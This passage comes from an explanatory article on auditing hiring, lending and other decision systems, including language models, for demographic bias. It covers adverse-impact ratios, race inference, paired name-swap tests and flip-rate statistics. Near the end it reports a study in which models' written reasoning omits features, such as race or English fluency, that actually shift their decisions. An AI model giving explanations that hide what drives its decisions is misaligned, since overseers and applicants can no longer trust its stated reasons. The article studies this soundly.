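| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are corrected for running hundreds of tests. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants rises to 17.6% of positions. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The affected positions received many applications, so 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

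If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 points.

Even pooling positions by occupational group hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. For computer and mathematical jobs as a group, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only group whose combined ratio fell below the threshold, and it had just 8 positions with enough data on Black applicants.

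An audit by sex alone would also have missed much of the adverse impact. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men, yet 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that figure may come from the method, which compares each group with the most selected combination of race and sex. The highest rate tends to be higher when there are more groups, partly by chance.

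In the interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Bana said that, roughly, models over-selected a group for some jobs and under-selected it for others. The published counts suggest that averaging large disparities at some positions with small ones at others mattered more. Adverse impact on white applicants was very rare, and the pooled rates still show Black applicants almost 6 points behind. Such averaging can hide a problem even if the disparity never reverses direction. New York City's sample calculation for its hiring audits appears to pool data across employers in the same way.

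The finding is surprising partly because the models were not given applicants' names, résumés or race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use. An earlier pymetrics-funded study inspected seven models and found that their training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. But a model that meets a constraint on its training data can still violate it for the people who later apply. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance with balloons that can pop, and people in poverty may approach risk differently from people who have never missed a meal. The models also learn from current employees, who may not be diverse. The data can't be used to test either explanation.

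The study has other limits. It covers one vendor, whose models scored gameplay, so it provides no direct evidence about language models that read résumés. The data end in 2022. In addition, 16% of applicants reported living in the United States and 54% gave no country, so US employment law may not apply to many of the positions. The data also include no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation without such a measure, but it doesn't establish that an employer broke the law.

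### Applicants rejected everywhere

Each applicant in the pymetrics logs has the same ID across employers, so the logs can show whether the same people fail at one employer after another, which an audit of each position separately would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with an independence baseline. For a person who applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the product of the three firms' rejection rates, which is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. These products are then averaged over everyone who sent the same number of applications. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, the baseline for four applications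 would be about 3%. The observed rate was higher than the actual baseline for every number of applications, by more than chance can plausibly explain.

The excess has two likely sources within the tool. Forty-two models served more than one company, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both, though few people applied to such a pair. More often, different models gave similar weights to the same gameplay. Pymetrics stored and reused gameplay for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant throughout that period.

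Differences between applicants could also produce an excess. If some people are weak candidates for most jobs, they will fail more often than the baseline predicts even when every employer decides independently. As a check, the researchers analysed an earlier field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The baseline fitted well there. For four applications, it predicted that 33.3% of applicants would get no callbacks, and 28.9% got none.

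This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. With few weak candidates, the fictitious applicants' results should fit the baseline whether or not employers share a vendor. The researchers acknowledge that lacking data on applicant quality limits this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

The study also included a simulation, which was possible because the models always give the same score to the same gameplay. In it, 495 models scored 939 applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulation restricted people to models linked to their real choices by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

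### When nobody recorded race

The race comparisons above use a minority of the applicants, because about 60% have no race on file. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, so some positions may have almost none. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be underestimates, because they left out affected people who didn't report their race and positions where too few people did. That is probably right for the totals, but the impact ratio at a given position could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race do better or worse in the games than people who don't.

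Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for credit other than mortgages. This makes direct discrimination harder, but it also leaves lenders without the data to check for racial disparities. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must collect and report applicants' race.

The usual substitute is to infer race from a person's surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US regulators have used in cases against car lenders. For surname s, area g and race r, it estimates

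P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′. Census data supply both ingredients, the racial mix of people with a given surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area. Suppose, with only two groups for simplicity, that 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's area is home to 0.03% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 0.03)/(0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 67%.

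The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, since relatives share surnames and may live near each other. A common variant adds first names. Neither version would have worked on the pymetrics data, which contained no names.

Xin and colleagues tested the variant with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the most probable race, and 81% of the labels were correct. But the method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white.

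Errors like these usually shrink a disparity because they mix the groups. Suppose a tool selects 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75, and the method confuses these two groups as often as it did in North Carolina. About 23% of the people it labels Black would be white, which raises that group's apparent selection rate to 48.4%. About 11% of those it labels white would be Black, which lowers the white group's apparent rate to 58.3%. The ratio becomes 0.83, so the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

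This calculation assumes that mislabelled people fare the same as the rest of their true group, but they often don't. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing the groups would alone have cut that gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it rose to $3.42. The method relies on address, so it is more likely to label Black people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums also vary by area. The effect may be unusually strong here because the premiums were area averages for a standard driver, not prices quoted to individuals.

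A larger sample won't remove the bias that comes from inferring people's race. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds in simulations that uncertainty about individuals' race generally adds little to the variance of a disparity estimate. A large audit with inferred labels can therefore report a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows with mortgage data that the bias also changes with the cutoff, which is the probability required before assigning a label.

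Better statistical methods can remove some of the bias. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) introduced a correction that reduced error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded facts. That assumption is risky for a résumé screener, which might respond to the name itself.

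### Putting limits on the gap

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that inferred labels alone generally can't determine the size of a disparity. They can still give a range that contains it, which is sometimes narrow enough to be useful.

The best example concerns tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that each taxpayer is Black, then uses it to calculate the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The probabilistic estimate counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The linear estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability and takes the difference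 between the line's values at 0 and 1.

Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 20 of them. Another 1,000 each have a 20% probability, and the IRS audits 8 of them. The probabilistic audit rates are (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8)/1,000 = 1.76% for Black taxpayers and (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 8)/1,000 = 1.04% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.72 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap is (2.0 − 0.8)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 2 percentage points.

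To see when the true gap D lies between the two, let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b be the estimated probability. In large samples, and if the probabilities are accurate,

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)]/Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]/Var(b)

The first equation's covariance is positive if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second equation's covariance is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the probabilistic estimate is below the true gap and the linear estimate is above it. When both are negative, the probabilistic estimate is above the true gap and the linear estimate is below it.

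Elzayn and colleagues checked these conditions on about 2.5 million tax records that they could match to North Carolina voters with self-reported race, and both covariances were positive. Across 148 million returns for 2014, they estimated the gap at 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range depends on North Carolina being a reasonable guide to the rest of the country, and in some checks the researchers reweighted its taxpayers to resemble the national population. A more cautious method that doesn't rely on these conditions couldn't establish which group was audited more.

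The researchers couldn't explain the gap from the logs alone, because the IRS learns what a taxpayer underreported only by auditing them. So they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different audit policies for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants faced fewer audits than other claimants when the simulation targeted the largest total underpayments, but more when it targeted overclaimed credits, which is closer to the real policy. Much of the disparity came from the choice of target, as with the health algorithm that predicted costs.

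*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the same two estimates to gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. The resulting ranges are up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. The approach needs true labels for a small part of the data, which a company might get from a voluntary survey or by matching its records to a public file. For example, an employer could survey some applicants about their race, use their answers to check the two covariances, and infer race for everyone else. If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates fall on the same side of the true gap and the method gives no range.

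## Testing with pairs that differ only in group membership

Decision records can show that a system selects one group less often than another, but they rarely show why. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district, asked GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5, and calculated impact ratios. When only a 5 counted as a selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants. When a 4 also counted, white applicants were selected at higher rates, and when a 3 also counted, the rates were nearly equal. None of these ratios could show whether the model was responding to race or to real differences in qualifications. A paired test can distinguish the two because both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications.

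### From fictitious applicants to language models

Social scientists have run tests like this on people, called correspondence experiments, for at least fifty years. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, about 9.7% of applications with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with 6.5% with distinctively Black names. The economists assigned the names at random, so differences in education or experience couldn't explain the gap. Kline, Rose and Walters later found a smaller gap of 2.1 percentage points in their experiment on large US firms.

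A human recruiter who receives the same résumé under two names will notice, so experiments on recruiters vary the résumés and use large samples to average out the differences. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so an auditor can send it the same application under both names as often as necessary. The test is still artificial because no real hiring decision depends on it, and adding realistic detail to the prompt can change the result.

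### How to build a pair

The auditor first needs a base document. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses profiles of fictitious candidates written for real job advertisements, with schools and past employers taken from databases matched to each job's area and industry. Gaebler and colleagues used the teachers' real résumés and interview transcripts. Real documents are closer to what a model sees in use, but they contain clues that can contradict a new name, so the team removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges, and any mention of a husband or wife, being a mother or father, or ethnic background.

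The next step is to signal group membership. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408. To choose names, they trained a statistical model on a sample of 100,000 voters from North Carolina's voter file to predict race and gender from a name, then kept the twenty names most strongly associated with each group. They also asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This check is easy to skip, but a model that doesn't pick up the signal will pass the test whatever its biases are.

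The prompt has to stay the same within each pair. Repeating the whole test with other prompts can show whether the result depends on the wording. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into another language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability". They also tried leaving out the interviews, telling the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The disparities in GPT-3.5's ratings changed a little but persisted each time.

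Because a model's answers can vary at random, the auditor either runs each version several times or reduces the randomness, usually by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used a temperature of zero and took one answer per profile. However, answers can still vary at that setting. Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Fair*, set the temperature to zero for nine models that judged text for bias, and one of them gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 71% of cases.

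The last step is to compare the answers. Gaebler and colleagues compared average ratings from eight models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Yes-or-no answers call for a different calculation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. In 22,628 pairs it gave both candidates the same answer, which reveals nothing about which name it favours. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named candidate (call this number b), and in 443 it advanced only the Black-named one (c). The gap in callback rates depends entirely on these disagreements:

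gap = (b − c)/N = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favour each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 in the formula is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt that the gap exists.

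Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it cancels out the variation caused by some jobs and profiles being more likely to get a yes than others. If an auditor ignored the pairs and compared two separate groups of 24,024 candidates with the same callback rates, the equivalent statistic would be about 66.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these weren't fully independent because each job advertisement supplied four of them. The researchers checked whether this mattered by resampling whole advertisements from their data 2,000 times and recalculating the gap each time. The 95% confidence interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion held.

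Whether a 2.12-point gap is large depends on the overall callback rate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were rare, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that white-named applicants got 50% more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so white-named candidates got only about 2% more callbacks. But it also rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones, which is probably the better comparison for a tool used to screen people out.

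### Why hiring studies disagree

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of fourteen models to favour white-named candidates. Of the other thirteen, all released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-named candidates and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The table gives five examples, where a positive gap means the model favoured white names.

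| Model | Release | Overall yes rate | Only white-named candidate advanced | Only Black-named candidate advanced | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

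Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku showing the largest gap at 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that post-training, which teaches a model how to behave after it has learned from raw text, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. They also note that a gap in either direction is unequal treatment.

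One old model is too few to establish a trend. Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite result in an early-2024 version of GPT-3.5, which rated Black teaching candidates higher than white ones. The model update, the task or the richer application materials could each explain the difference.

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found a strong preference for white-associated names in résumé ranking. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 first names on 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they selected the 10% of résumés that matched it best, then tested whether any group was overrepresented. White-associated names were overrepresented in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names were overrepresented in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names were never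 overrepresented in comparisons with white men's names.

The two studies used models for different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. An embedding model doesn't output a decision about a candidate, so training a chatbot to give fair answers might have no effect on this kind of ranking.

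Ranking also magnifies small differences. When many copies of the same résumé are ranked for places in the top 10%, a slight change in similarity can decide which copies get in, whereas a yes-or-no verdict changes only if the name moves the candidate across a threshold. The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that favoured white names, not the size of the advantage, so it can't be compared directly with a gap of 2 or 3 points.

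The choice of names can also affect the results. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. This made the simulation more realistic, but the models may have favoured the white names partly because they were more familiar. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of race would need equally common names.

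### Producing pairs by the thousand

Hiring tests can reuse one prompt with thousands of names and jobs. Testing a chatbot's general behaviour requires a much wider range of questions, and the responses are often free text with no correct answer to compare them with.

Romero-Arjona and colleagues use metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks a relation between two outputs instead of checking either one alone. For example, nobody can verify every result of a search for "mystery" in an online bookshop, but sorting the results by price should return the same books as sorting them by title. Their method, Meta-Fair, uses 14 such relations to test for bias. GPT-4o mini writes the pairs of prompts, the model under test answers them, and either a judge model or a fixed rule decides whether the answers differ in a biased way.

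| Relation | Example of a change | What counts as bias | Pairs flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | Skills for an engineer, or for a Catholic engineer | Judge's verdict | 42% | 98% |
| Names | Business advice for Khadija, or for Teresa | Judge's verdict | 14% | 87% |
| Sentence completion | What a child dreams of becoming, or a child from a poor family | Judge's verdict | 85% | 100% |
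| Reused ranked list | Whether tips for a pansexual athlete also suit any athlete | Judge's verdict | 20% | 74% |
| Score | Reliability of a homeless person, or of a landlord, from 1 to 5 | Scores differ by 3 or more | 3% | 92% |
| Ranking | Best leadership styles for a gay leader, or for a lesbian leader | Rank correlation below 0.3 | 32% | 100% |

The team ran 3,350 pairs through each of 11 models and flagged 29% of the results overall, ranging from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. In a separate experiment, nine judge models caught 83% of the biased cases when they saw both prompts and both answers, but only 40% when they saw just the second prompt and its answer. They also raised more false alarms when they saw the whole pair.

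Two people then reviewed 670 of the flagged results, and the paper reports that 92% were correct. That figure excludes 86 results that the reviewers rejected as invalid, usually because the change to the prompt had altered the question. For instance, asking for personal development tips "from a Taoist perspective" should produce different tips. If the invalid results count as false alarms, the share of correct flags falls to about 80%. The judge's instructions add to this problem by stating that a change of group should never justify a different answer, which isn't always true.

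A simpler way to produce many test cases is to write sentences that already contain the answer and change only the name. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this with politicians, countries and companies in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. One sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims did not hold up when partners tried to verify them. A model asked to label the subject "credible" or "not credible" should choose "not credible", whether the sentence is about Sweden or Algeria. The team wrote about 1,000 such templates for each of 12 tasks and ran them through 16 models in three languages with four prompt styles, which produced 1.9 billion data points.

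To score an entity, the researchers give each label a value, with higher values for more favourable labels, and average the values using the model's probabilities. They call the result s. They then compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores that all entities of that type receive in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ)/σ

Suppose "credible" scores 1 and "not credible" scores −1, and the model gives Sweden a 10% chance of being credible. Sweden's score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the average for all countries is −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, Sweden is two standard deviations above the average (δ = 2), so the model rates it much more favourably than most countries. Averaging δ over many sentences gives the entity's overall bias score.

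Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277 and countries in the Global South −0.053. Politicians from the left and centre scored higher than those from the right, and women scored higher than men. Some results depended heavily on the task. Israel, for example, scored above average on three tasks but −0.427 on detecting breaches of international law. Prompts in Chinese or Russian produced smaller differences than prompts in English but didn't reverse them.

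Because the templates are synthetic, the team also measured bias on real news, social media posts and financial text. For two versions of Llama 3, scores on real and synthetic text had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98, which is good evidence that the templates capture the same tendencies. It's harder to tell how much those tendencies matter. If the model treats most entities alike, dividing by σ can turn a tiny difference in probability into a large score. In the example above, the model would still label Sweden "not credible". The researchers also acknowledge that some scores may reflect real-world knowledge rather than unfairness, which seems likely for North Korea.

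### Separating bias from random variation

Contact centres use language models to grade their staff's calls on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details that shouldn't affect the grade and measured how often an answer changed between yes and no, which they call the counterfactual flip rate. They also ran the original transcripts several times to get a noise baseline, the flip rate to expect when the inputs are identical.

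| Change to the transcript | Verdicts that flipped | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | n/a |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% | 2.2 |
| Name and language suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% | 5.9 |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| Name and language suggesting another religion | 9.2% | 5.4 |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% | 12.6 |

More than half of the verdict flips that occur when only the name changes are therefore due to the models' ordinary inconsistency. An auditor who reported the 6.0% without a baseline would greatly exaggerate how often the name changed the verdict.

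Subtracting the baseline can also make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a model says yes to a transcript with probability p₁ under one name and p₂ under another, and each run is independent. The flip rate between the two names exceeds the average flip rate for identical reruns by

(p₁ − p₂)²

If changing the name lowers the chance of a yes from 90% to 80%, the flip rate between names is 26%. Identical reruns would flip 18% of the time under the first name and 32% under the second, an average of 25%. A 10-point disadvantage therefore adds only 1 point to the flip rate. By the same calculation, an excess of 2.2 points could mean names reversed the verdict on 2.2% of transcripts, or shifted the chance of a yes by about 15 points on every transcript.

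Counting flips in each direction avoids this problem. In the same example, only the first name gets a yes 18% of the time, and only the second name gets a yes 8% of the time. The difference is 10 points, exactly the size of the disadvantage, because random flips in the two directions cancel out. McNemar's test and OpenAI's name-swapping study rely on the same property. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 11.7% of the hiring pairs, twice the rate of GPT-3.5-turbo, but the disagreements split almost evenly between the two directions and left no significant racial gap.

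Rerunning identical inputs can also miss inconsistency that appears only when the input is edited. Llama-3.2-3b never changed its verdict on an identical transcript, yet its verdicts flipped 13% of the time on average across all the changes in the contact-centre study. Some of those flips may reflect bias, but some models react to almost any edit. A stricter test would check whether changing the group causes more flips than replacing a name with another from the same group, such as Emily with Anne.

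Before running the test, auditors should decide how large an excess counts as a failure. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a format in which each test case includes the expected threshold, the purpose of the prompt, and the context of the conversation.

### What matched pairs miss

A name can suggest class and age as well as race or gender, because parents' choices vary with income and education, and names go in and out of fashion. Meta-Fair, for example, took its names for testing gender from the most common American names of the past century, so they may suggest people of quite different ages. If a model treats Lakisha worse than Emily, an auditor can't tell from that pair whether the model reacted to race, assumed poverty or both.

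An applicant who loses an interview because of their name is disadvantaged whatever the model inferred from it, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem or predict who else it affects. Auditors can narrow down the cause by stating other facts about the applicant outright. The profiles in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* held age, education and work history constant, which gives a model less reason to guess them from a name. Using many names for each group also helps, because auditors can easily spot a gap that comes from two or three unusual names. Adding names doesn't help if they all share the same association with class. Lists of the most distinctive names are also risky because many Black Americans have names that wouldn't make the list, and a model may treat those applicants differently.

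Matched pairs also miss bias based on what people have done, such as taking the career breaks mentioned earlier, or on how they write, such as using a dialect that is more common in one group. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the teachers' applications they studied, and the impact ratios hardly changed. They could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

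Auditors can change the language as well as the name. In the contact-centre study, adding Spanish words or phrases such as "Inshallah" raised the flip rate by about 3 to 4 points compared with changing the name alone. But the two transcripts then differ in more than the name, and a model might have a legitimate reason to grade them differently, for example if a customer couldn't follow the Spanish. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet to check that each change preserved the meaning, and it rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion variants. Claude-4-Sonnet also had the lowest flip rate of the 18 models, which may be partly because it had already removed the variants that it would have treated differently. Changing only the name makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in grades, but changing the language too is closer to how people differ in practice, so it makes sense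 to run both tests and report them separately.

Finally, a paired test can't detect unequal accuracy. In the hiring example at the start, the model advanced 65% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men. If it undervalues experience that qualified women are more likely to have, it could produce that gap without ever changing a verdict when the auditor swaps the names. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate either, since a model that rejects everyone has a flip rate of zero. In the contact-centre study, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini matched human graders about equally often, at 81% and 79%, but had average flip rates of 6.3% and 10.9%. Measuring accuracy for each group requires real cases with known outcomes, so an auditor who has such records should use them alongside the pairs.

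## Finding biases that nobody listed in advance

All the paired tests described so far began with an auditor choosing an attribute, such as race or gender, so they could only find biases that the auditor had thought of. An employer could swap the names on résumés without learning that its screening model also marks down people who write informally. Automating the questions doesn't solve this. The software in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) writes realistic questions, but someone still has to tell it which attribute to test. OpenAI's name-swapping study used a model to find how ChatGPT's answers differed, but the researchers chose the attribute.

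### A search that writes its own hypotheses

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also automated the choice of attribute. Many language models write out their reasoning before they give a decision, and the researchers looked for features of the input that shift the decision without appearing in that reasoning as a justification. They call these unverbalized biases, using "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

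In one example, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect that race mattered. The difference within a single pair could be random, so the method needs many pairs.

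The search starts with a set of cases, such as 1,336 résumés for a software job. Software groups similar cases into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases, without seeing the audited model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a decision. For each concept, it describes one edit that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. A cheaper model then applies both edits to many cases, which produces a paired test for every concept.

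Some edits change more than the concept being tested. For a concept about the prestige of an applicant's school, the edits replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college, so the pair also differed in level of education. A judge model therefore rates up to 100 pairs per concept, and the pipeline drops the concept if fewer than 75% of them isolate it well. It also drops concepts that the audited model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.

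Testing begins with 200 cases and adds more in stages. At each stage, the pipeline applies McNemar's test to the pairs in which the decision flipped. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant one, so the pipeline demands stronger evidence early on. If z* is the threshold for a single test on all the cases, and t is the share of cases used so far, then a concept passes early only if

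z > z*/√t

For example, with 100 concepts, a standard correction for multiple tests sets z* at 3.48. After 200 of the 1,336 résumés, a concept needs a z of 9.0, so even 80 flips in the same direction wouldn't be enough. The threshold falls to 4.9 halfway through and 3.48 at the end. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once its estimated chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

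A last filter removes concepts that the audited model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where its decision flipped. For GPT-4.1 on the hiring task, the filters had this effect:

| Filter | Concepts left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by o3 | 260 |
| Duplicates removed | 257 |
| Poorly isolated concepts removed | 90 |
| Concepts cited in ordinary responses removed | 76 |
| Concepts cited when decisions flipped removed | 31 |
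| Concepts without a significant effect removed | 6 |

Three of the six were versions of gender and three were versions of race.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models released in 2025, using the résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The pipeline flagged 52 biases. In the table, the effect is the percentage-point difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

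| Favoured feature | Task | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Hiring | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Female applicant | Loans | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Female applicant | Admissions | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Hiring | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
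| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
| Proficient English | Loans | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

The gender and race results are in the same direction as those for most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They are weak evidence that o3 can propose unexpected biases, because the researchers prompted it to pay special attention to factors such as protected attributes. The language results are more interesting because a standard demographic audit would not have covered language.

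The experiments took 3.9 million requests, about 2.3 million of them to the audited models, and cost $5,043. The paper reports this as $97 for each of 52 biases, but it counts four versions of gender bias in Claude Sonnet 4's hiring decisions separately. Only six of the 52 concern something other than gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and dividing the total cost by those six gives about $840 each.

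Filtering out concepts that the model openly cites makes sense if the goal is to learn what its reasoning leaves out. It is less suitable for a fairness audit, because rejecting someone for a bad reason is still unfair when the model states that reason. The filter also removed some of the largest effects. In a follow-up test, proficient English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses, so it didn't count as unverbalized.

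The pipeline reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in university admissions, mainly because the model's responses discuss demographics so freely. For one concept, 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned race, sometimes as a point in an applicant's favour, so the pipeline dropped that concept without measuring its effect. A fairness auditor should test such concepts too and report them separately.

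### What a discovered influence proves

A statistically significant result shows that a feature affects decisions, but not whether it should, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat each finding as a candidate for further audit. One such feature is English proficiency. Gemma 3 12B approved a dental hygienist named Li Wei for a $3,064 loan when the application was in flawless English, but rejected the same application when it contained grammatical mistakes. Grammar is poor evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, and it may be a proxy for national origin. But a job answering customers' letters does require good English.

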